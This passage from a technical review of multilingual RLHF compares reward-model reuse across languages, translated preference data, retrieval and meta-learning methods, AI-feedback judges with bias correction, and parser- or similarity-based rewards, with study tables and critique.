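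They then used each reward model to optimise a policy in each language, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling. Every policy started from a model fine-tuned on example outputs in its own language. The win rate is the share of cases in which a judge preferred the optimised policy's output to the starting policy's, so 50% means no improvement. Native or advanced speakers judged the English and Spanish outputs, with these results for summaries:

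| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

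Reinforcement learning did little for dialogue, so the speakers judged only best-of-n for that task. A Spanish reward model gave English dialogue a win rate of 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for the English one. The paper's headline figure of over 70% is based only on that 71.4% result. The English reward model gave Spanish dialogue a win rate of 52.0%, compared with 56.4% for the Spanish one. Each best-of-n figure is based on 100 judgements, so the margin of error is 9 or 10 points and the 52.0% is not evidence of improvement.

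Across the two tasks, the speakers judged 22 combinations in which the reward model came from another language. The win rate was above 50% in all of them. In 12, it was higher than with the native reward model, but never by more than 4.8 points, which is within the sampling error. These results support the claim that a foreign reward model is about as good as a native one, but not that it is better.

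A large language model, PaLM-2-L, judged summaries for all 30 pairings of different languages. It agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. In its judgments, the foreign reward models averaged 58.8% and the native ones 58.7%. The English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, averaging 64.7% against 59.3%. But it was trained on at least 60% more ratings than any of them, so its advantage may come from the quantity of data. The four pairings that fell below 50% all used a Russian or Vietnamese reward model on German or English summaries.

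Wu and colleagues could not predict which source language would work best. Neither the amount of pretraining text in a language nor similarities in grammar or writing system explained it. Even a reward model's accuracy on labelled data in the target language correlated only weakly with how much it improved a policy in that language (the rank correlation was 0.1). English was most often the best source. On this evidence, a developer working on Norwegian has no reason to expect Swedish comparisons to work better than English ones, though the study included no pair of languages as close as Swedish and Norwegian.

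The reward models were also rather weak. The English dialogue model chose the preferred answer in 68.4% of Spanish pairs, while a simple rule based on length did so in 68.1%. The Russian results support reuse better. A reward model trained on the 2,627 Russian pairs was right on 64.4% of new Russian pairs, while the English model, trained on 22,076 pairs, was right on 76.3%. There were only 135 test pairs, and the length rule scored 71.1%, but the comparison shows how a large foreign dataset could be more useful than a small native one.

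Reusing the reward model doesn't remove the need for other data in the target language. When the researchers replaced the native examples for the initial fine-tuning with machine translations, the summaries became substantially worse. Part of the decline came from a mismatch in style between the source datasets. Quality fell less with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, which can only choose among the answers that the starting policy produces and so can't help if they are all in poor Norwegian.

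### Translating the comparisons instead

Before anyone tested reuse, developers who wanted RLHF in many languages translated their training data. In 2023, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues released Okapi, a collection of translated instructions and preference data for 26 languages, with about 42,000 comparisons in each. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang and colleagues, 2024) studied how preference optimisation transfers across languages in the policy, but left open whether reward models transfer.

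Wu and colleagues compared reusing a reward model with training a new one on translated data. They machine-translated each language's summary ratings into the other five languages, trained a reward model on each translation and used it for best-of-n. Averaged over the 30 pairings, the win rate according to PaLM-2-L was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for reusing the original reward model.

Most of that small difference comes from using English as the source language, where reuse averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%. With the other five source languages, the two methods came within half a point of each other. The results don't show that translation is generally harmful, but they give no reason to use it, especially since it requires a separate reward model for every target language.

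### Whether a foreign reward model is harder to exploit

Surprisingly, a reward model trained in another language sometimes does better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the change of language may protect against over-optimisation. Suppose that highly rated Spanish summaries in the training data contain the word "además" (moreover) unusually often. A Spanish reward model may learn to reward the word itself, and a Spanish policy can then raise its score by adding it everywhere. A German policy trained with the same reward model almost never writes "además", so it can't exploit that error. The preferences that carry over to German are more likely to be general ones, such as a preference for summaries that match the document.

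The researchers looked for signs of this by testing how well word counts alone could predict a reward model's scores. They fitted a linear regression from word counts to scores. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains, was 0.65 when reward models scored text in their own language and 0.63 when they scored text in another.

This evidence is weak because the difference is only 0.02, and a lower R² could also mean that the reward model's scores are noisier in a language it handles less well, since word counts can't predict noise. The poor results from translated data also fit the hypothesis, because a reward model trained on that data is in the policy's own language and so is easier for the policy to exploit. But translation errors would produce the same result, as the researchers acknowledge.

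A proper test would optimise the policies much further. Best-of-64 moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and none of the summarisation policies trained by reinforcement learning moved further than 4.4. Wu and colleagues saw no over-optimisation in this range. Gao and colleagues found it by continuing to optimise until the true score fell, which nobody did here with a foreign reward model. Even if the hypothesis is right, it covers only errors tied to particular words, and not, for example, a preference for long answers, which an English reward model will also apply to German.

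### English training against machine-translated training

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, repeated the comparison with more recent models and more data. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used each version to train Bradley-Terry reward models from two multilingual language models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, an English benchmark of labelled pairs, which they also translated.

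The table compares the English-trained reward model with the one trained on translations into the test language. The last two columns give the English-trained model's lead in two of the benchmark's four categories.

| Test language | Base model | Accuracy, translated training | Accuracy, English training | Lead in chat (points) | Lead in reasoning (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | Llama | 75.0% | 79.3% | +7.2 | +6.9 |
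| Spanish | Qwen | 75.5% | 78.1% | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Italian | Llama | 73.0% | 79.0% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Italian | Qwen | 75.8% | 79.0% | +6.1 | +3.2 |
| Korean | Llama | 67.3% | 71.6% | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Korean | Qwen | 68.5% | 72.8% | +2.3 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | Llama | 65.6% | 70.2% | −14.0 | +26.7 |
| Chinese | Qwen | 69.4% | 72.2% | −11.1 | +16.9 |

English-trained models scored higher on average in every row. But in Chinese, the whole advantage came from reasoning, a category that includes mathematics and several programming languages. Without that category, the English-trained models were behind by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. In ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model was right only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing. A developer building a Chinese chatbot would therefore get the wrong impression from the average.

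The Korean and Chinese reward models in this experiment were trained on machine translations of the same English pairs, so no Korean or Chinese speaker had compared any answers. If the translation garbled some of the text, as it may well have done with program code, the translated training set was a damaged copy of the English one. The result is a good argument against translating preference data, but it can't show that English comparisons are better than native ones. The earlier summarisation study was fairer in this respect because it used the human ratings in Seahorse, and its native and foreign reward models performed about equally well.

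Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language and generated four answers to each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then ran DPO on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. With the English reward model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The resulting policies did at least as well as those from the translated reward models, with a tie in Chinese. A language model judged the comparisons, so the win rates reflect its judgments rather than the preferences of Spanish speakers. The procedure offers a way around DPO's need for labelled pairs in the target language, because an English reward model can supply the labels.

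### Preserving what the base model already knows

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that a multilingual language model already represents many languages well, and that reward training on English disturbs those representations least.

They took passages that exist in all five languages and recorded the model's final internal representation of each version. They made the five representations of each passage the rows of a matrix and computed its largest singular value as a share of the sum of all its singular values. This share is 1 if the five rows are identical and one fifth if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. A rise in the share after reward training means the model represents the five versions more similarly than before.

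The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original language model, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The collapse was stronger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's translated reward models were also less accurate. A separate check suggested the representations were worth keeping. In Llama and Qwen, the vectors for English words and word-parts have about the same range of lengths as those for the other four languages, which is not the case in two models pretrained mostly on English.

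The account is plausible, but the measurements don't confirm it. All the Korean training data in this experiment was machine-translated, so its poor quality may have disturbed the model more than its language did. More similar representations also may not always be worse. Transfer relies on the model treating an inaccurate Korean answer somewhat like an inaccurate English one, and this measure can't distinguish that helpful similarity from a loss of useful detail.

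If the account is right, preserving the base model's representations helps only in languages that the base model already represents well.

### Bodo and Santali

Bodo, spoken mainly in north-eastern India, seems to lie beyond that limit. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated a request for instructions on hotwiring a car, with a safe and an unsafe answer, from English into Hindi and Bodo. They scored the answers with a publicly available 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo the unsafe answer scored −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 1.19 gives a 77% predicted probability that people would prefer the unsafe answer.

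One example could be a fluke, so the researchers translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They then measured the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one on 700 pairs per dataset and language. Accuracy across the 24 combinations ranged from 43.8% to 62.5%, and most results were within a few points of 50%. The lowest, for Santali on a safety dataset, is too far below 50% to be chance. There the reward model was apparently responding to something in the text that correlated with unsafe answers, and training a policy against that reward model would have made the policy less safe.

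These test pairs also came from machine translation. The researchers checked the translations by hand, but any remaining errors would lower the measured accuracy, and translation systems are likely to make more errors in Bodo than in Hindi. It is therefore unclear exactly how much of the failure is due to the reward model. Either way, English reward training was not enough to produce usable scores on this Bodo text.

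### Retrieving labelled examples

Ghosal and colleagues propose a remedy called RELIC that leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. It places labelled examples from a better-resourced language before the Bodo prompt, in the hope that the reward model can infer from them what separates a good answer from a bad one. Choosing the examples is difficult. Random ones hardly helped and sometimes made the results worse.

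RELIC picks related languages, such as Hindi or Bengali, by comparing the average embedding of their texts with that of the Bodo texts. Each related language has a bank of 5,000 answers labelled good or bad. RELIC also needs 1,000 labelled answers in Bodo, though these don't have to come in pairs.

The next step is to train a retriever, a small model that selects examples from the bank. For each labelled Bodo answer, the retriever proposes 25 good and 25 bad examples, which make 625 possible pairs of one good and one bad. The reward model scores the Bodo answer once with each pair placed before it. The best pair is the one that gives a good answer its highest score or a bad answer its lowest. Training adjusts the retriever to rank that pair first. For a new, unlabelled Bodo answer, the retriever chooses up to eight examples, and the reward model scores the answer with those examples placed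 before it.

The table shows accuracy on the safety dataset with the larger reward model. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that trains the retriever to find relevant examples.

| Language | No examples | Retriever trained for relevance | RELIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodo | 54.3% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

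RELIC had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations, ranging from 57.9% to 77.7%. Both of its main components helped. On the safety dataset, the new training objective alone raised average accuracy across the four languages from 57.8% to 64.3%. The banks of related languages alone raised it to 64.1%, and the two together raised it to 68.1%.

It is less clear that the reward model has got better at judging Bodo. RELIC chooses examples separately for each answer, so the reward model scores the two answers in a test pair with different examples in the prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. The retriever has learned from 1,000 labels to attach examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. If it can tell good answers from bad, its choice of examples can produce the right ranking even when the reward model gets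 no information from the answer itself.

Two simple experiments would help to settle this. One would give both answers the same examples, and the other would train a plain classifier on the same 1,000 labels. Ghosal and colleagues included neither in their comparisons with RELIC, and they did not train a policy with the improved scores. For a developer who only needs to rank answers, it may not matter which component improves the scores. But a policy trained on those scores would be optimised against the retriever as well as the reward model, and could learn to exploit both.

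### Learning a starting point from other languages

The meta-learning method of Lin and colleagues, which needs as few as 100 pairs in the target language, does change the reward model's weights. Ordinary training on several languages looks for weights that suit all of them at once. Meta-learning looks for weights that become good after a little further training on any one of them. For a reward model, it works as follows:

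1. Choose a few of the languages that have plenty of comparisons.
2. For each one, take a small batch of pairs and make a trial update to a copy of the current weights.
3. Measure the loss of each updated copy on fresh pairs in the same language.
4. Change the original weights in the direction that would have reduced those losses, averaged over the languages, and repeat.
5. Finally, start from the resulting weights and train in the ordinary way on the target language's 100 pairs.

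If w is the vector of weights, L the loss in one language and α the size of the trial update, steps 1 to 4 minimise the average over languages of

L(w − α∇L(w)).

Setting α to zero turns this back into ordinary multilingual training.

A simplified case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the loss in each language is (c/2)(w − b)², where b is the best weight for that language and c determines how fast training approaches it. Language A has b = 0 and c = 1, while language B has b = 6 and c = 0.2. Ordinary training on both settles at w = 1, close to A, because errors in A cost more. With α = 0.5, a trial update removes half of the error in A but only a tenth of the error in B. The meta-learning objective therefore has its minimum at w = 2.36, closer to the language that learns slowly. (The experiments used a cheaper approximation, which would move the starting point less far.)

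The main experiments used Okapi's translated comparisons, with up to 16,000 pairs from each of four Romance languages for the meta-learning stage. In the table, a 270-million-parameter policy trains against a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model whose training included 100 pairs in the target language. The win rates are against the untrained policy.

| Target language | Meta-learning | Ordinary multilingual training, then 100 pairs | 100 pairs only |
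| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 66.2% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Catalan | 63.3% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Romanian | 85.2% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| Arabic | 76.9% | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Slovak | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |

The 33.4-point gain mentioned earlier matches the difference between the first and last columns for Indonesian. The gains for most other languages are much smaller. In French and Catalan, nearly all the benefit comes from having data in other languages, and meta-learning adds less than two points.

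The gains also shrink in a larger model. With 7.1 billion parameters and the DPO version of the method, meta-learning beat training on the 100 pairs alone by 5 to 8 points in French, Catalan and Romanian, and beat ordinary multilingual training by 1 to 5. It matched or beat a baseline that used GPT-4o to translate prompts into a better-resourced language and the answers back. With 40,000 target-language pairs, ordinary multilingual training did better in all three languages. Meta-learning is therefore mainly useful where comparisons are very scarce, which is the situation that matters here. Extending it to more languages also takes little computing time, since the meta-learning stage for the larger reward model took ten hours on one processor and each adaptation took 15 minutes.

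The main weakness is that the reward model judging every contest was trained on the full preference dataset and had the same architecture as the reward models under test. A high win rate thus shows agreement with Okapi's translated comparisons, and possibly with errors that the two reward models share. The starting policy was also very weak. In a Romanian example from the smaller DPO model, the untrained policy replied in English, so the meta-trained policy could beat it without writing good Romanian. The meta-trained policy's reply was mostly in Romanian, with malformed phrases and repetition.

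### From Spanish to Santali

The studies that support reuse cover languages such as Spanish, Italian, Turkish and Korean, which have large amounts of text on the web. Wu and colleagues say that lower-resource languages might behave differently, and the results for Bodo and Santali suggest that they do. How closely a language is related to English seems to matter less. In the meta-learning experiments with French as the target, starting points learned from three groups of languages gave similar win rates: Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; and Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada.

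The label "low-resource" can be misleading. Lin and colleagues count Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada as low-resource languages, and their method works in Malayalam and Kannada. Ghosal and colleagues treat all three as high-resource languages from which to borrow examples for Bodo. Success in Kannada is therefore weak evidence about Bodo. How much text in the language the base model was pretrained on probably matters most, and there can be plenty of it even if nobody has collected any preference comparisons.

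Reusing an English reward model is a reasonable starting point for a language with plenty of raw text but no preference data. It should work best for qualities such as accuracy and relevance, but the Chinese chat results show that it can still fail in particular kinds of conversation. For a language like Santali, the base model may lack the features any reward model would need. In that case, a hundred comparisons are unlikely to be enough, and the base model may first need further pretraining on Santali text.

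A developer can find out which situation applies with a fairly small test. If native speakers compare 200 pairs of answers written directly in the target language, the reward model's accuracy on those pairs has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that performs at chance.

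## The case for replacing human comparisons with a language model's judgements

A developer without Norwegian comparisons can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge Norwegian answers. Researchers call these judgements AI feedback and the model a judge. A judge works from written instructions, costs little per judgement, and is still available to judge new answers after the policy changes.

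Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has two forms. In the original form, a language model labels pairs of answers, and the developer trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the labels. This replaces the human annotators but still requires a preference dataset. In direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), the language model scores each answer as the policy produces it, and that score is the reward, so the developer doesn't need a preference dataset in the target language.

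### Labelling pairs for a reward model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe both methods. The first works as follows:

1. Write a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and two answers numbered 1 and 2, ending with words such as "Preferred Response=".
2. Read off the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next word, and rescale them to add up to 1.
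3. Swap the two answers, repeat, and average the results.
4. Train a reward model to predict the averaged probabilities, then train the policy against it.

The judge sees each pair in both orders because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer for its position. Suppose a judge gives an answer 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The label is the average, 65%, and the loss on that pair is lowest when the score gap is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If the label simply named that answer the winner, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The developer can also ask the judge to explain its view before choosing, which raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%.

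The reward model still needs preference data with good coverage, but that is much easier to get when labels are cheap. The developer can generate pairs of Norwegian responses that differ in ways the existing data don't cover, and label a new batch after every round of training without calling annotators back.

### Using the judge's score as the reward

For direct AI feedback, the instruction asks for a score instead of a choice. A Norwegian one might read:

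> Vurder svaret nedenfor på en skala fra 1 (svært dårlig) til 10 (utmerket). Legg vekt på om svaret er riktig, om det besvarer spørsmålet, og om det er skrevet på godt og naturlig norsk. Svar bare med ett tall.

(Rate the answer below on a scale from 1, very poor, to 10, excellent. Consider whether it is correct, whether it answers the question, and whether it is written in good, natural Norwegian. Reply with one number only.)

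Lee and colleagues don't simply take the number that the judge would write. They take the probability of each score from 1 to 10, compute the average score under those probabilities, and rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. Here are two invented answers:

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Average | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.3 | 0.40 |
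| Answer B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.7 | 0.27 |

The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so a developer who read only the written score would usually see a tie, but the average scores would still differ.

The judge's instructions don't have to be in the target language. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) chose direct AI feedback because they assumed no Norwegian preference dataset was available, and they wrote their judging instructions in English. The judge wrote an evaluation ending in a score out of 10, and a program extracted the score, or used 3 if it couldn't find one.

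Lee and colleagues argue that the direct method avoids the drift described earlier, in which a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. A general-purpose judge was never trained on the initial policy's answers, so it does not go out of date in this way. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. The direct method also needs the judge to score every answer during training, whereas a dataset needs to be labelled only once, so a developer on a fixed budget can afford a larger judge for labelling.

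A language model judge might be more lenient in Norwegian than in English, and nothing in the method would reveal it. Its ratings on a ten-point scale may therefore not provide the common scale that Bradley-Terry scores lack.

### Early comparisons with human feedback

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a relatively harmless assistant using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", in place of human labels for harms. One aim was to be able to change the objective without collecting new labels. The method replaced only part of the human feedback, because the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues point out that the experiment did not directly compare human and AI feedback.

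Lee and colleagues made that comparison in English, using Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. A large model labelled the pairs, and a much smaller one was the policy. People then ranked the policies' outputs for summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. The table shows how often people preferred the first policy named in each row. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

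| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a small judge against baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Direct AI feedback from a small judge against baseline | 74% | 66% |
| Direct AI feedback against reward model, same small judge | 60% | not tested |

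On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained with AI feedback, 76% when it was trained with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

The small judge's labels matched human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge, yet policies trained on either judge's labels beat the baseline by similar margins. In helpful dialogue, the direct method worked even when the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

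Lee and colleagues compare the large judge's 78% with an estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators. The comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been confident. They also noticed that AI feedback sometimes produced less fluent summaries, with run-on sentences. They found no significant difference when they checked 70 examples, but the observation matters more for a language in which the policy is already less fluent.

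*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites this comparison as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Newer evidence from Icelandic, a smaller language, is less reassuring, although it concerns only evaluation. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better Icelandic and asked native speakers to compare its text with the original model's. The speakers chose the trained model in 80% of comparisons, leaving out ties. On 25 pairs, Claude Fable 5 chose it in 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 54%. A developer who had relied on Gemini would have concluded that the training barely helped. Twenty-five pairs are too few to rank the judges, but the gap shows that the choice of judge can greatly change the result.

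### What the judge supplies instead of comparisons

The strongest argument for using a language model as a judge where comparisons are missing is that written criteria can specify whether each feature should count for or against an answer. The model already has the features from pretraining, as a reused reward model does, so it can assess Norwegian answers without Norwegian comparisons. In the earlier example, a million English comparisons left even the sign of the inflection weight m undetermined. A one-sentence instruction to penalise wrong inflection determines that sign, provided that the judge recognises the error and follows the instruction.

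It is much harder to specify in instructions how much each quality should count. A developer can write that a factual error outweighs any number of inflection errors, but most trade-offs, such as how much friendliness makes up for an extra paragraph, are less simple. Human comparisons reflect these trade-offs implicitly, because each annotator has to weigh all the qualities at once. When the instructions don't settle a trade-off, the language model relies on what it learned in training.

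Most chat models were themselves trained partly on human preference data. Most of the public datasets described earlier are largely or wholly in English, and commercial developers rarely publish theirs. AI feedback therefore moves part of the need for preference data from the target language to whichever languages the judge's developer used. Like reusing an English reward model, it assumes that preferences carry over between languages, but developers using the judge can override some of them with written instructions. They can't use the matrix Σ to check the judge's coverage if the judge is a commercial model whose internal features are hidden.

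Lee and colleagues' judges are a partial exception. They had learned from example answers to follow instructions, without reinforcement learning, and still gave useful labels. A judge apparently does not need preference training, at least in English. But the examples reflect somebody's idea of a good answer, so the judge's standards still come partly from human choices.

### Correcting biased labels with a small human sample

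*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer an answer with the probability that the judge does. The consequences depend on how the judge's labels differ from people's. Suppose people prefer the accurate answer in 75% of pairs, and the judge's label matches theirs except for a random 40% of labels, which are flipped. The judge then chooses the accurate answer in 55% of pairs. The fitted weight on accuracy drops from 1.10 to 0.20, but an accurate answer still scores higher than an inaccurate one.

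A systematic bias can reverse the order, and as with human annotators, collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Known biases include favouring longer answers and models similar to the judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such biases using human labels for a small sample of the pairs the judge labelled.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each of 10,000 Norwegian pairs contains a formal and an informal answer, and the judge chooses the formal one in 62% of them. Norwegian speakers label another 200 such pairs, which the judge also labels:

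| | People choose formal | People choose informal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge chooses formal | 86 | 36 |
| Judge chooses informal | 4 | 74 |

On these 200 pairs, the judge chooses the formal answer 61% of the time and people choose it 45% of the time, a bias of 16 points. Subtracting this bias from the judge's 62% on the large sample gives 46%. In a Bradley-Terry model with formality as the only feature, this correction changes the weight on formality from ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 to ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, so the policy would learn to write less formally instead of more.

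The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone, so the 10,000 AI labels add about as much information as 76 more human labels would. The gain depends on how often the judge disagrees with people, which is 20% of the time here. If the judge had disagreed with 40% of the human labels at random, the standard error would have been 4.5 points, and the developer would have done better using the human labels alone.

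Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the loss used in DPO. The corrected loss is

The estimated loss is the average loss with the judge's labels over all N judged pairs, minus a correction. The correction is the average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label) over the n pairs with both labels.

The bracket is zero when the human and the judge agree. When they disagree, it equals minus the score gap in favour of the judge's choice, so the correction pushes the gap towards the human choice. This push doesn't weaken as the gap widens. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gaps on a few disputed pairs, so training needs early stopping or some other limit. The theory avoids this problem by assuming bounded rewards.

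In one bound on the policy's shortfall, the term for human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. By that measure, a developer whose judge disagrees with people on 5% of pairs needs a quarter as many human labels as one whose judge disagrees on 20%.

The method was tested on datasets with trusted labels. To imitate a poor judge, 40% of the labels were flipped at random, and the trusted labels were then restored for a fifth of the pairs. The last row of the table instead uses a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. All figures are win rates judged by a language model or classifier, and the opponents differ between tasks.

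| Task | All labels mixed, no correction | Corrected | Trusted labels throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovers most of the loss caused by the bad labels. But random flips are the less harmful kind of error, and the comparison leaves out a policy trained only on the trusted fifth. In the formality example, human labels alone were the better choice at this level of noise, so such a policy might have done as well. Xia and colleagues' second method, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, showed smaller gains in a more realistic summarisation test, where two language models that agreed on 78% of pairs supplied the labels. The correction raised the win rate there by only 1.4 to 2.3 points.

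English human labels can't correct a judge's errors in Norwegian. Xia and colleagues' method weights each human-labelled pair by how likely the policy is to have produced its answers, and a policy responding to Norwegian prompts almost never writes English ones. The weights would be close to zero, so the correction would fail. A developer using this method still has to collect some Norwegian comparisons, perhaps a few hundred, though Xia and colleagues did not test the method across languages.

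### Grammar parsers

Some methods replace human comparisons without using a general-purpose judge. SAGA, the method behind the Icelandic comparison above, uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists have built parsers for many languages that have no preference data.

The model writes 8 or 16 continuations of the first few words of a sentence. For Icelandic, each continuation gets the score

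R = 0.8(0.5 + 0.5cs) + 0.2m,

where c is the share of its sentences that parse, s is the average quality of those parses and m measures the variety of its vocabulary. With c = 1, s = 0.6 and m = 0.9, the score is 0.82. If no sentence parses, it is −1. The best continuation becomes the preferred answer. The rejected one is the continuation whose score lies closest to two standard deviations below the average, which avoids using complete gibberish. If the gap between the two scores is large enough, the pair goes into DPO training.

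The table shows the share of outputs with at least one valid sentence, before and after training a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training used only the first parser.

| Language | Training parser | Independent parser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish, two rounds | 69.0% → 93.8% | 86.0% → 99.0% |
| Icelandic, one round | 70.4% → 88.7% | 75.8% → 80.3% |
| Norwegian, one round | 66.5% → 94.5% | 89.0% → 97.5% |

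Native speakers preferred the trained model in Danish (69%) and Icelandic, but not in Norwegian (52%). The Norwegian test used a different model, whose grammar was already nearly perfect. Icelandic speakers rated the trained model as more fluent but hardly more grammatical, so the evidence for better grammar in Icelandic comes from the parsers.

Models can over-optimise even against a grammar checker. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also trained Icelandic models by reinforcement learning against the same parser. One method raised the success rate on the training parser to 82.7% but lowered it on the independent parser to 71.8%, below the starting model. A second round of SAGA in Icelandic also lowered the score on the independent parser below its starting point.

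A parser can reward well-formed sentences, but it can't check whether they are true, relevant or safe. The Icelandic model became worse at reading comprehension. The Danish and Norwegian parser often assigns an agreement error the same structure as the correct sentence, so it could easily miss "en stor hus". The Icelandic parser rejects such errors, but it also rejects about 12% of correct sentences.

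### Similarity to a reference text

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Tibetan translation and headline writing. To compute the reward, they used an embedding model to turn the output and a reference text into lists of numbers. If the similarity s between the two lists exceeds a threshold τ, the output's score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. The total reward is 1.5 times this score, plus 1 if the output doesn't mix languages.

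The researchers describe the language check as a hard constraint, but the weights make it only a penalty. A mixed-language output with perfect similarity gets 1.5, while a purely Tibetan one with a rescaled similarity of 0.2 gets 1.3.

The method did less damage to the model's other abilities than ordinary fine-tuning on the reference texts. After translation training, the model trained with this method scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than the fine-tuned model. Language-model judges also preferred the headlines it wrote.

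This reward suits tasks where a good output has a known meaning. It needs no preference data, but it needs reference texts, and the researchers also used parallel Chinese and Tibetan sentences to adapt the embedding model. It is poorly suited to open-ended requests for advice, because it can't reward an answer for being better than the reference and will penalise a helpful answer that takes a different approach.

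### Contrasts among a model's own answers

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) makes preference pairs from a model's own answers. The model answers each prompt 64 times in the target language, and a reward model scores the answers. Each pair consists of the highest-scoring answer and one that scores about two standard deviations below average, as in SAGA. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

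CroCo is a variant of Hong and colleagues' procedure, with 64 answers per prompt instead of four. Its reward model learned its preferences from English comparisons. CroCo uses the model only to rank answers to the same prompt, so an offset in scores between languages does not affect the ranking.

The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters. On difficult open-ended requests in seven languages, including English, a Qwen judge preferred the trained 9-billion-parameter model to the original in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. A Mistral judge preferred it in 51.1% to 56.9%. The judges disagreed on whether the smaller model had improved in Danish, where Qwen preferred the trained version in 61.0% of comparisons and Mistral in 49.3%. On a set of language and knowledge tests, the larger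 model gained half a point in Norwegian, which was not among the training languages.

CroCo can reward any quality that the English-trained reward model recognises in the target language, but it can't teach the policy distinctions that the reward model misses, such as between correct and incorrect inflection in a language it handles poorly. The policy's own ability also limits CroCo, as it limits best-of-n sampling. Answers from other models might be better written, but training on them reduced the benefit.

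## A Norwegian model trained without Norwegian preference data

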